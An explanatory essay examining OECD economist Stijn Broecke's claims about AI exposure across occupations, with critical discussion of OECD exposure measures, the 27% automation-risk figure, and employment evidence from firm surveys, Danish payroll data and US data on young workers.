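# Stijn Broecke on which occupations and workers are most exposed to AI

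## What Broecke argues, and how AI differs from earlier automation

For most of the past half-century, economists who worried about automation focused on jobs in factories and back offices, where robots and computers took over repetitive work. Their concern now extends to engineers, lawyers and managers, because artificial intelligence (AI) can draft, analyse and reason in ways that earlier machines could not. Stijn Broecke, a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects statistics and advises the governments of mostly rich countries, has spent several years studying what this means for workers. In *AI and work* (2022), Broecke wrote that AI's effect on highly skilled occupations "contrasts markedly with the impact of previous waves of automating technologies", and added that higher exposure "may not necessarily be a bad thing for workers".

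An occupation's exposure to AI is the extent to which it relies on abilities or tasks that AI can perform. A high exposure score does not mean that employers are using AI or that jobs will be lost.

Broecke leads the OECD's future of work initiative and, according to the OECD's speaker profile, co-edited the 2019 and 2023 editions of the *Employment Outlook*, the organisation's flagship report on labour markets. Broecke also supervised the research that the 2022 essay relies on most, as Alexandre Georgieff and Raphaela Hyee, who carried it out, acknowledge in their OECD working paper. Much of the support for the argument therefore comes from Broecke's colleagues, so agreement between OECD papers is not quite independent confirmation.

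### The task view of work

The argument depends on a way of thinking about jobs that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out in a 2003 paper on computers and skills. They treated a job as a set of tasks and called a task routine if it follows rules explicit enough to program, such as posting payments to a ledger or fitting the same part to every car on a line. A task is non-routine if even people who do it well cannot state all the rules they follow. Diagnosing an illness is a non-routine cognitive task, and cleaning a cluttered hotel room is a non-routine manual one.

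Until recently, computers and industrial robots did only what programmers had spelled out. As computing became cheaper, employers bought machines to do bookkeeping and assembly-line work, and kept people for work such as caring for patients and cleaning hotel rooms. The machines also made some of the remaining workers more productive, such as analysts, who can do more with a spreadsheet than with a pencil.

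Much routine work was in middle-paid jobs, such as those of clerks, bookkeepers and machine operators. Higher-paid professional jobs and lower-paid cleaning and care jobs involved less work that a programmer could specify. As a result, employment grew in high-paid and low-paid jobs while middle-paid jobs shrank, a pattern known as job polarisation. Broecke's essay does not discuss this. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021), a policy brief that lists Broecke as its contact, says earlier automation affected low- and middle-skilled workers, but in the essay a year later Broecke wrote only of "lower-skilled workers". That term fits factory workers reasonably well, but it obscures the fact that a low-paid cleaner was less at risk from computers than a better-paid bookkeeper.

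Automation depends less on explicit rules when it uses AI. A machine-learning system learns patterns from examples, such as thousands of scans with their diagnoses, so nobody has to state the rules that a radiologist follows. According to *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026), generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) mainly affects non-routine tasks, including scientific research, programming, creative writing and illustration. Generative AI could also affect many workers whom technology had historically affected less, according to the OECD's *Beyond automation*.

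Levels and Schokker (2026) sort tasks partly by whether they need no human involvement, a check on the machine's output, or human judgement throughout. They also separate knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. They argue that jobs disappear where written knowledge is sufficient and the output is so reliable that nobody has to check it. So even if AI can do a non-routine task, the employer may still need a person who can tell whether the answer is right.

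### The 2022 essay, step by step

Broecke published the essay, "AI and work: will it be different this time?", in a quarterly review from the research institute of the consulting firm Capgemini. Broecke starts from the OECD's 2019 *Employment Outlook*, which concluded, "We are not heading for a jobless future anytime soon." The OECD was worried about people with little education, many of them in routine jobs. Broecke notes that manufacturing employment fell 20% over two decades, while the share of highly skilled jobs rose 25%. The OECD therefore called for investment in education and skills.

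Broecke names four abilities in which AI had made great progress: information ordering (arranging things by a given rule), memorisation, perceptual speed (comparing letters, numbers or shapes quickly) and deductive reasoning (applying general rules to particular cases). Broecke writes that all four relate to non-routine cognitive tasks, and concludes from this that the most exposed occupations are highly skilled ones, including business professionals, managers, engineers and lawyers.

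This is the weakest step in the essay. Most of the abilities on the list would suit a routine job about as well as a professional one, since clerks also arrange records and compare numbers. The measurements also predate the large language models behind today's chatbots, as they cover AI's progress between 2010 and 2015, according to the OECD brief. Still, the claim that AI can do non-routine cognitive work is much better supported now than when Broecke made it. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* reports that by 2026 the best models could match or exceed human experts in several domains.

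The rest of the essay is mostly reassuring, provided workers have the skills to use AI effectively. Broecke cites the finding in Georgieff and Hyee's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022) that, between 2012 and 2019, greater exposure to AI went with higher employment growth in occupations where people use computers a lot. Broecke also cites an OECD survey in which 55% of employers that had adopted AI agreed that it had made highly educated workers more important. Because workers need those skills to benefit, Broecke recommends training and consultation with staff.

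Broecke also suggests that professionals might be safe because they may have what OECD researchers call bottleneck skills, which experts judged machines could not yet replicate. The essay's examples are complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction. But complex problem-solving is itself non-routine cognitive work, which Broecke says AI has begun to do. Further improvement at it would support Broecke's opening claim and weaken this reason for thinking professionals are safe.

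### Four claims that need separate evidence

Read quickly, the essay runs as a single chain from what AI can do to who will suffer. It contains four distinct claims:

1. AI can perform non-routine cognitive tasks.
2. Highly skilled occupations are the most exposed to AI.
3. AI has so far cost few jobs.
4. Some groups of workers may fall behind.

None of the first three entails the next.

An AI system that can draft a legal argument can usually fill in a form too, and form-filling is not done mainly by highly skilled workers. An occupation's exposure depends on how much of the job consists of tasks that AI can do, including routine ones. In Broecke's chart, general and keyboard clerks rank eighth of 36 occupations, just ahead of teachers. Progress in other branches of AI could change the ranking again. *The OECD AI exposure measure* distinguishes occupations exposed mainly to language and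 reasoning systems from those exposed to robotics and machine vision. As InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* points out, a data entry keyer and a warehouse operative may both score high, although they face quite different threats.

High exposure also doesn't determine what happens to jobs. Employers first have to adopt AI and then decide what to do with the time it saves. *Workers' exposure to AI* notes that exposure measures capture what AI could technically automate, not whether automation would pay or how it would affect employment. Egger (2026) summarises an OECD conference held in spring 2026 in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt*. Daniel Rock of the Wharton School made a similar point there, saying that exposure means workers' tasks could change, not that AI will replace or assist them. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, told the same conference that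 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 9% in 2023. The share was 52% among large firms and about 17% among small ones. An accountant in a small firm may therefore be as exposed as one in a large firm but much less likely to have an employer that uses AI.

Adoption, in turn, can raise or lower employment. Demand for workers falls when a machine takes over their tasks (the substitution effect) and rises when automation lowers costs and so increases sales (the productivity effect). Suppose ten people draft 100 contracts a week, and AI halves the hours each contract takes. The drafters are equally exposed to AI whatever happens to orders, but the firm needs five people if orders stay at 100, ten if lower prices raise them to 200, and fifteen if they reach 300.

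OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that an occupation can survive the automation of many of its tasks because customers want a human being or because institutions need someone to hold accountable. OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. Marguerita Lane, an OECD colleague of Broecke's, made a similar argument to Canadian parliamentarians. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she expected AI to transform exposed occupations such as engineering and did not predict that they would disappear. However, the small number of job losses so far does not prove that exposure is harmless, since many firms have barely started using AI.

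Finally, total employment can stay stable while some groups gain and others lose, and workers can be worse off without losing their jobs. *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, another OECD paper, reports no sign that AI has lowered overall employment. It identifies poorer access to AI-related jobs and to AI tools that raise productivity as the main risk for women, older workers and people without tertiary education. Broecke can therefore hold that professionals are the most exposed to AI and still worry most about low-skilled workers.

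### How the argument developed from 2023 to 2026

Broecke returned to the subject in June 2023 in a podcast, *Stijn Broecke on AI and the labour market* (2023), and in a printed interview in *The future of employment in an AI-driven world* (2023), both from Ius Laboris, an international alliance of employment law firms. Broecke makes all four claims in the interview, but with more concern about the scale and speed of change. Broecke said AI was "likely to affect every single occupation in every single sector". Labour markets can cope when old jobs disappear and new ones are created, but workers need time to move between them, and rapid adoption might not allow it. Broecke remained optimistic about the long term but acknowledged the chance of "being proven wrong".

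Broecke's account of employment also shifted. In the essay, Broecke had stressed faster growth in exposed occupations with high computer use. In the interview with Ius Laboris, Broecke said that firms and occupations more exposed to AI "might experience slower growth". Broecke compared them with occupations rated at high risk of automation, based on an estimate of how much of their work machines of all kinds could do. Those occupations had mostly kept growing, but more slowly than others. The two statements are compatible, since the essay's finding concerned computer-heavy work and the interview concerned exposed work in general. But they create rather different expectations, and Broecke did not reconcile them.

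By November 2023 Broecke was again presenting the finding of faster growth, in Dutch slides for a lecture to SAI, a Belgian computing association. The slides, *De impact van AI op de arbeidsmarkt* (2023), used the four claims almost word for word as titles, but narrowed the one about jobs to say that AI had so far had little effect on staff numbers *within a firm*. The chart under that title shows answers from 743 employers in finance and manufacturing that had already adopted AI. The answers come from a survey whose report, *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), Broecke wrote with Lane and Williams. A survey of adopters cannot measure the jobs lost when a firm without AI loses customers to a firm that has it. Another slide listed lower staff costs among employers' main reasons for adopting AI, which is in slight tension with the claim that AI had little effect on staff numbers.

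The OECD's 2023 *Employment Outlook* included a chapter, *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, with a qualified finding in its title, "no signs of slowing labour demand (yet)". In *The impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), slides presented in Costa Rica in May 2024, Broecke attributed the small effect on jobs to low adoption, modest savings, firms' habit of shrinking through departures instead of layoffs, and labour shortages that led firms to move workers to other posts. All of these conditions can change, and adoption already has. Shrinking through departures also protects people who have a job more than those looking for their first.

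The 2024 slides also contain a more substantial revision. A year earlier, Broecke had thought AI would likely widen inequality between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. Broecke now qualified that view, allowing that AI "may be especially helpful for the low-skilled, and those with less experience" and citing a study of call-centre agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Broecke still warned that some groups might fall behind.

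In June 2026 Ius Laboris published *How is AI impacting work and what might happen next?* (2026), a conversation between Broecke and the German employment lawyer Burkard Göpfert. Its written introduction describes the picture as still emerging and credits Broecke with having "busted some myths", but doesn't specify the myths or mention any change of view. The OECD has since become more specific about who is at risk. Its December brief on surveys in 14 countries, *The employment impact of AI* (2026), still reports no widespread displacement, but says AI appears to pose a larger risk to early-career workers and employees of large firms, as well as the low-skilled.

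## How the OECD measures exposure, and which occupations come out on top

Broecke's claim that highly skilled occupations are the most exposed to AI rests on one ranking, by Georgieff and Hyee, of 36 occupations in 23 OECD countries. Other OECD measures put different occupations at the top, mostly because each measure counts something different. In a 2021 expert survey, construction and farm workers face the greatest risk of automation. On a 2026 index, AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of clerical work.

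### Progress in human abilities

Georgieff and Hyee adapted a method developed by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. It starts with nine applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, reading comprehension and strategy games such as chess. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected test results for each, such as error rates in recognising images. Felten and colleagues used these results to score how much each application improved between 2010 and 2015.

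Felten and colleagues then connected the applications to jobs. They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 52 human abilities, from memorisation to physical strength. For each application, they asked 200 gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform whether it could be used for each ability. The share who said yes became the strength of the link between the application and that ability. Georgieff and Hyee acknowledge that nobody knows these workers' backgrounds and that the workers may not be AI experts.

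The last ingredient is how much each occupation uses each ability. Georgieff and Hyee took this from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers report how often they do 33 tasks, such as reading letters, and decided themselves which abilities each task requires. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*P*ⱼ = Σₐ (*s*ₐⱼ × *p*ₐ)

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ × *P*ⱼ)

Here *p*ₐ is the progress score of application *a*, and *s*ₐⱼ is the share of gig workers who linked it to ability *j*. Adding up the products of the two across all applications gives *P*ⱼ, AI's progress in ability *j*. The exposure of occupation *i*, *E*ᵢ, is the sum of AI's progress in all abilities, weighted by how much the occupation uses each one (*w*ᵢⱼ).

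In an invented example with only two applications, language modelling has a progress score of 0.4 and image recognition has 0.8. If 75% of gig workers see a use for language modelling in information ordering and 50% see one for image recognition, AI's progress in that ability is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. For physical strength, the shares are 5% and 10%, which gives 0.1.

| Invented occupation | Weight on information ordering | Weight on strength | Exposure before rescaling |
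|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 |
| Furniture mover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 |

Georgieff and Hyee then rescaled the results so that the least exposed occupation in any country scores 0 and the most exposed scores 1. In the invented example, the clerk would get 1 and the mover 0, even if AI's progress in both applications doubled. The scores therefore rank occupations but don't measure how capable AI has become, and a score of 0.87 doesn't mean that AI can do 87% of a job.

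Business professionals have the highest average exposure score across countries, 0.87, and cleaners and helpers the lowest, 0.26. The average is 0.64. Managers, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals come just behind business professionals, and legal, social and cultural professionals are sixth. These ranks fit Broecke's description, but general and keyboard clerks are eighth, customer service clerks tenth and numerical clerks eleventh, all ahead of doctors and other health professionals, who are fifteenth. The ranking separates desk work from physical work more clearly than high-skilled from low-skilled work.

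One reason is that the survey records how often people do a task, not how difficult it is. Reading can count as much for a clerk who reads documents all day as for a lawyer who does, although the lawyer's documents are usually harder.

The survey also covers physical work poorly. Only two of its 33 tasks are non-cognitive, and Georgieff and Hyee had to drop 17 abilities, all physical or sensory, because no task in the survey required them. This made little difference to the ranking, which kept the same pattern when they used American data on abilities instead.

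A more serious omission is AI's effect on other machines. Drivers score below average because Georgieff and Hyee treat the physical side of driving as robotics, even though AI may be essential to a driverless car. The measure probably understates how much AI could affect manual workers.

Exposure also depends on which country people work in. The average occupation scores 0.72 in Finland and 0.52 in Lithuania. Business professionals score only 12% higher in Finland than in Lithuania, but food preparation assistants score more than twice as high. Georgieff and Hyee suggest that machines had already taken over some physical tasks in Finland, which left workers with more reading and paperwork. If so, earlier automation can make a manual job more exposed to AI.

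The progress scores stop at 2015, so large language models may have made the ranking obsolete. Andrew Green, who wrote the OECD's 2023 chapter on AI and jobs, reviewed several attempts to update it. Felten and colleagues recalculated their scores using language modelling alone, and teachers rose to the top. Researchers affiliated with OpenAI asked whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time a task takes, and found that exposure rose with pay and education. The OpenAI result supports Broecke more strongly because Felten and colleagues reused their original estimates.

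### The expert survey behind the 27% figure

Exposure to AI is only part of the risk of automation, which also depends on robots and other machines. In *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), Lassébie and Quintini estimated this wider risk using a survey in which experts from several fields of AI rated how far machines could replicate 98 skills and abilities. Lassébie and Quintini then averaged the ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to the skills that matter most in the job.

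Construction and extraction workers came out at the highest risk, along with workers in farming, fishing and forestry. Production and transport workers were at somewhat lower but still high risk. Managers and community and social service workers were among the safest.

This survey is the source of the widely quoted OECD figure that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment. Lassébie and Quintini's figure is 28% because they include more countries. According to BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023), an occupation counted as high-risk if it used more than 25 of 100 skills and abilities that experts considered easy to automate. That is hard to reconcile with Lassébie and Quintini's finding that only 18 to 27% of the skills in the riskiest occupations are highly automatable, because some of those occupations would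 miss a cutoff of 25 in 100.

Green's chapter instead defines high-risk occupations as the riskiest quarter of all occupations. If every occupation employed the same number of people, that quarter would account for 25% of jobs no matter what machines could do. The 27% figure therefore doesn't mean that experts expected 27% of jobs to disappear, or even that they judged 27% of jobs to be highly automatable. The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace* introduces the figure as "taking the effect of AI into account", which is accurate but could lead readers to forget that the figure also covers robots.

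Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic have the largest shares of employment in high-risk occupations, while Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden have the smallest. On Georgieff and Hyee's measure, occupations in the United Kingdom and Sweden are more exposed to AI than average, and those in Hungary and the Slovak Republic are less exposed. The comparison is imperfect because the exposure averages don't account for how many people work in each occupation, but using the 27% figure to identify the countries most exposed to AI would still be a mistake.

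The same reversal occurs between occupations. Building workers have below-average exposure to AI but a high risk of automation, while managers have high exposure but a low risk. Robots explain part of the difference. The measures also differ, because the survey counts skills at which machines were still poor, while Georgieff and Hyee measured how much AI had improved. AI can improve quickly at some of a manager's tasks and still be unable to do the others.

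### Do bottleneck skills still protect professionals?

Broecke suggested, based on the expert survey, that bottleneck skills such as complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction might protect professionals. The OECD's *Changing skill needs in the labour market*, a web page on its current work, still gives much the same reason for thinking that high-skilled occupations are at lower risk.

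However, the OECD conducted the survey in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of Broecke's three examples, complex problem-solving is now the most out of date. AI systems can solve problems in mathematics and programming that most professionals couldn't, and they can work through long tasks with little help. They are less dependable when nobody has defined the problem, as when a client's stated request isn't what the client needs, but this gives workers narrower protection than Broecke described.

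Social interaction is harder to judge. An AI system can hold a fluent conversation, but a lawyer may also have to win the trust of a frightened client or notice that a witness is holding something back. In 2025 the OECD rated AI on nine scales, including one for social interaction. It placed AI at level 2 or 3 on each, where level 5 means full human equivalence. That supports Broecke, although a 2025 rating is already old for this technology.

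Senior managers may be protected more by their responsibility than by their skill. Green observes that chief executives are among the occupations most exposed to AI, but that firms will probably always need a human at the head for legal and ethical reasons, however many of the tasks AI can do. This protection covers few people, though, since no law makes a company employ, for example, the analysts who prepare the chief executive's briefings.

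The word "bottleneck" is also misleading, because it suggests that one missing skill is enough to prevent automation. Lassébie and Quintini's risk score is an average, so a job in which AI can do almost everything gets a high score even if the one remaining skill is indispensable. An indispensable skill is a good reason to expect a professional occupation to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep all its jobs. If lawyers spend a third of their time with clients and AI takes over most of the rest, firms will still need lawyers, but perhaps fewer of them.

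### The AI Capability Gap index

In 2026 the OECD published a measure of exposure based on what AI can do now rather than how quickly it has improved. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of occupations in nine domains. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, these are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including about one's own thinking), learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence.

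The OECD's AI and Future of Skills team developed the scales with more than 50 outside experts. The OECD compares the level a job requires in each domain with the level AI has reached, and a smaller gap means higher exposure. The index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews, making it much more detailed than Georgieff and Hyee's list of 36. Experts could hardly assess every task in so many occupations by hand, and in 2025 the OECD proposed using AI and statistical inference to extend a smaller set of judgements to the rest. If it did, some of the scores depend on how well an AI system assesses jobs.

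The gaps are smallest in routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that people can write as rules. They are largest in occupations that require judgement in context, an understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility. Clerks and managers are therefore far apart in this ranking, although they are fairly close in Georgieff and Hyee's.

As another invented example, suppose AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction. A filing clerk needs level 2 in both, which AI meets. A senior manager needs level 4 in language and level 5 in social interaction, so AI is one and three levels short. If both spend their days reading and sorting information, Georgieff and Hyee's method could still give them similar scores, because it doesn't measure how well they have to do it.

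So the index doesn't refute Broecke's claim as worded. Broecke writes that highly skilled occupations "have been most exposed to the recent advances in AI", and AI may well have advanced most in abilities that professionals use a lot, while remaining further from doing their whole job than from doing a clerical worker's. But the index is a better guide to which occupations AI could come closest to taking over, and it points to clerical work.

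This also weakens the contrast Broecke draws with earlier automation. Computers have been taking over routine information processing for decades, and by the OECD's measure, that is the work where AI is now closest to meeting a job's requirements. AI also reaches further into professional work than earlier automation did. It can still be useful in an occupation whose requirements it is far from meeting. An AI system that can't replace a manager, for example, may still write most of the manager's reports.

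Digital Watch reports that the OECD did not intend the index as a prediction of automation or job loss. InvestmentNews nevertheless presented it as identifying the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk".

### What exposure scores leave out

An exposure score doesn't measure whether anyone has adopted AI. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* supplements exposure with data on how people use ChatGPT. Georgieff and Hyee used job advertisements in the United Kingdom and the United States between 2012 and 2019 to check whether exposure goes together with AI use. The share of advertisements asking for AI skills rose more in more exposed sectors. In the United Kingdom, a difference in exposure about as large as that between finance and public administration went with an extra rise of 0.33 percentage points. But education and public administration advertised few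 such jobs relative to their exposure. They may have bought AI from outside suppliers, used tools that need no special skills, or hardly used AI at all.

Taxes can also determine whether automation is profitable. Green notes that many countries subsidise investment in capital while taxing labour at much higher rates, which encourages firms to automate even when the savings are small. An occupation could therefore be equally exposed in two countries but lose jobs in only one. Regulation can have a similar effect, for example if one country requires a qualified person to approve a medical diagnosis and another does not.

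Exposure scores also can't include work that doesn't exist yet. Green cites research by Autor and colleagues showing that most Americans now work in job specialties that emerged after 1940. A list of the tasks people did in 1940 would have been a poor guide to how many jobs exist today.

Finally, exposure scores don't show how strong the productivity effect will be. Georgieff and Hyee cite the economist James Bessen's example of weaving. Machines took over 98% of the tasks needed to weave cloth in the nineteenth century, so weavers would have scored very high on any measure of exposure. But cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of weavers grew. Bessen argues that this growth doesn't last, because the first price cuts can bring in many new customers but later ones bring in fewer, and employment then falls.

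## What has happened to employment so far

In nineteenth-century weaving, the productivity effect was larger than the substitution effect. Economists can use theory to identify the condition under which this happens, but not to determine whether a particular occupation meets it.

Suppose AI reduces the time lawyers need for each contract by 1%. If sales don't change, the firm needs 1% less of its lawyers' time. If lawyers' pay makes up half the price of a contract and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 0.5%. Sales must then rise by about 1% to keep all the lawyers busy. For small changes, and ignoring what the AI costs, the general rule is:

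percentage change in employment ≈ *x* × (*e* × *s* × *p* − 1)

Here *x* is the percentage of working time saved, *e* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, *s* is the share of the price that goes to the workers' pay, and *p* is the share of the saving that the firm passes on. Employment rises only if *e* × *s* × *p* is greater than 1. In the example, *e* must be at least 2, or at least 4 if the firm keeps half the saving as profit. Nobody yet knows these values for a service that AI has only just made cheaper.

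The jobs gained may also go to different people. In an example from Green's chapter, a warehouse uses AI to bring shelves to its workers and needs fewer people to pick items. It also needs someone to maintain the moving shelves, and if lower prices bring in more orders, it may hire more packers and forklift operators. A study of pickers alone would show job losses even if total employment at the warehouse had grown.

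### Exposed occupations before generative AI

Georgieff and Hyee tested whether employment grew faster or slower in more exposed occupations between 2012 and 2019. Each of their 822 observations is one occupation in one country. They estimated this equation:

*Y*ᵢⱼ = *α*ⱼ + *β* × *AI*ᵢⱼ + *γ* × *X*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ

*Y*ᵢⱼ is the percentage change in employment in occupation *i* in country *j*, and *AI*ᵢⱼ is the occupation's exposure score, from 0 to 1. The term *α*ⱼ accounts for anything that affected all occupations in a country, such as a recession. *X*ᵢⱼ represents other influences, including trade and robots, and *u*ᵢⱼ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient *β* measures the relationship between exposure and employment growth. Georgieff and Hyee also estimated the equation for weekly working hours, and separately for occupations with low, medium and high computer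 use.

| Computer use in the occupation | *β* for employment | *β* for weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 13.26 (6.41) | −2.68 (0.90) |
| Low | −3.66 (13.19) | −4.83 (2.29) |
| Medium | 8.25 (18.36) | −4.12 (3.15) |
| High | 85.73 (36.46) | −3.19 (3.15) |

These estimates leave out the other influences. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

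Across all occupations, an exposure score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.3 percentage points more employment growth over the seven years. But this link was no longer statistically significant once Georgieff and Hyee accounted for almost any other influence, so they concluded that there was no clear overall relationship. In occupations where computer use was high, a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation, or 0.067) was associated with 5.7 percentage points more growth, with a range of roughly 1 to 10 points implied by the standard error. This link persisted when they accounted for trade, offshoring, software and robots, and when they compared occupations only within broad groups, such as professionals with other professionals.

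Even so, AI probably caused little of the extra growth. Green cites a US government survey in which only 3.2% of firms used AI between 2016 and 2018. A technology used by so few firms could hardly have raised employment in whole occupations by several per cent. More likely, employers wanted more managers, engineers and business professionals for other reasons, and these jobs also happened to score high on exposure. Georgieff and Hyee do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

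The results for hours are less favourable, as weekly hours fell more in more exposed occupations. Where computer use was low, a typical difference in exposure went with an extra fall of 0.6%, or about 13 minutes a week. The fall came from a rise in part-time work, including among people who wanted more hours. This evidence is only suggestive, because the link was no longer statistically significant when Georgieff and Hyee compared occupations within the same broad group. Given their standard errors, the estimates for low, medium and high computer use are also too close together to show that people who rarely use computers fared worst.

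Broecke's 2022 essay reports only the positive link. It omits the lack of a clear overall relationship and the fall in hours, even though the workers whose hours fell most resemble the less educated workers Broecke was worried about. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release and cover a recovery from the financial crisis in which employment grew by 10.8% in the average occupation. They are reasonable evidence that earlier forms of AI did not cause large job losses, but they provide very little evidence about generative AI.

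### What managers reported, and what they could miss

In early 2022, the OECD surveyed more than 2,000 employers and 5,000 workers in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lane, who wrote the survey report with Williams and Broecke, told Canadian parliamentarians that more than half of the firms using AI said it had not affected employment, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She said the rest were fairly evenly split between increases and decreases. Green adds that slightly more firms reported decreases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

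Anna Milanez's *Evidence from OECD case studies of AI implementation* (2023) covers nearly 100 cases in manufacturing and finance. According to Broecke's essay, most involved no reported change in the number of jobs, even in the parts of the firm that AI affected most. Where jobs were lost, firms moved people to other work or left vacancies unfilled. One Canadian maker of car parts became much more productive after introducing AI software to cut metal moulds, and it reduced its staff gradually through planned retirements. Other firms kept people on partly in case the AI proved less useful than they had hoped.

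Broecke later gave this reliance on departures rather than layoffs as one reason for AI's small effect on jobs. It better explains why the effect was slow than why it was small. A job that disappears when someone retires is still lost, although this is much less painful for existing workers than a layoff.

Reduced hiring is also harder for a survey to detect. A firm with 50 employees might plan to hire five more, then find that AI can do the extra work. If a survey asks the manager whether AI changed employment, the manager can truthfully answer no, since the firm still has 50 employees. A survey of the firm's workers would miss the loss too, because the five people who would have been hired don't work there. Managers can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

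Job advertisements can reveal some of this missing hiring. Green cites a study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who found that US firms more exposed to AI advertised fewer jobs that didn't require AI skills. They found no effect on total employment across industries or occupations. So there were signs of reduced hiring even before generative AI, when surveys and employment statistics showed little change.

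### Surveys and company records in 2026

The OECD repeated its surveys in more industries in 2026, with more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. Its December brief refers to 14 countries, but its description of the surveys names 13. Belgium and Poland took part only in the worker survey, so the employers come from the other 11.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported the preliminary figures in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs", 2026). Over the previous year, 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff and 11% had reduced it, while 12% of other employers had reduced theirs. If AI were already causing mass layoffs, more of the firms using it should be shrinking. However, the figures don't show that AI created jobs, since growing firms may be more likely to invest in it.

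Among employers that linked job cuts to AI, 38% had only stopped hiring, 28% had only laid people off, and 31% had done both. In this group, 47% said that early-career staff had suffered more than experienced staff. The group is small, because few firms had cut jobs and only some of those cited AI. These findings still support the OECD's warning about early-career workers, and they suggest that hiring is the best place to look for AI's effects.

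Other surveys of firms also find little change:

- The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment* (2026), reports US Census Bureau figures for the winter of 2025–26. Asked about the previous six months, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. The answers had been similar two years earlier.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to reduce it by 0.7% over the next three.
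- The European Central Bank found that firms in the euro area that planned to invest in AI expected to hire more than other firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Some seem to need extra people to introduce AI while the old way of working continues. If so, part of the hiring may be temporary.

All three rely on what firms say, so they could miss the five people who were never hired. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, avoided this problem by linking an official Danish survey of firms' technology to monthly payroll records. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier path. By late 2025, employment at the firms that had adopted AI had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment at firms that had not. The shortfall was 25% in occupations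 exposed to AI and 7% in others. The firms that adopted AI hired fewer people but did not lay off more.

Bonin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that AI has reduced employment in some firms, which is hard to reconcile with nine in ten executives seeing no effect. The results may differ partly because managers compare this year's staff with last year's, while the researchers compare it with the number the firm was on course to employ. But if some firms adopted AI because they expected a bad year, they would have hired fewer people anyway, and the study would overstate AI's effect.

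The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. According to the OECD brief, however, people who work for large employers face a larger risk. Both findings could be right, because Denmark is not among the countries named in the OECD surveys, and Bonin and colleagues studied only firms that started using AI in 2023. It is too early to conclude that either large or small employers are safer.

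The effect was too small to show up in Denmark's total employment. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms' adoption of AI.

### Young workers

If employers adjust mainly by hiring less, people looking for their first job should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this effect in US data from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much large language models could help with their tasks.

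Total employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. Even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The widely quoted 19% is the gap between these two groups of young workers. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had also risen by 10%. Just under half of the gap would have remained even if employment in the exposed jobs had not fallen. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

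Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, as in Denmark, and that base pay had hardly changed. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

It is still uncertain whether AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, making firms more cautious about hiring, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations. It is also hard to see why higher interest rates would affect a 23-year-old programmer so much more than a 40-year-old one.

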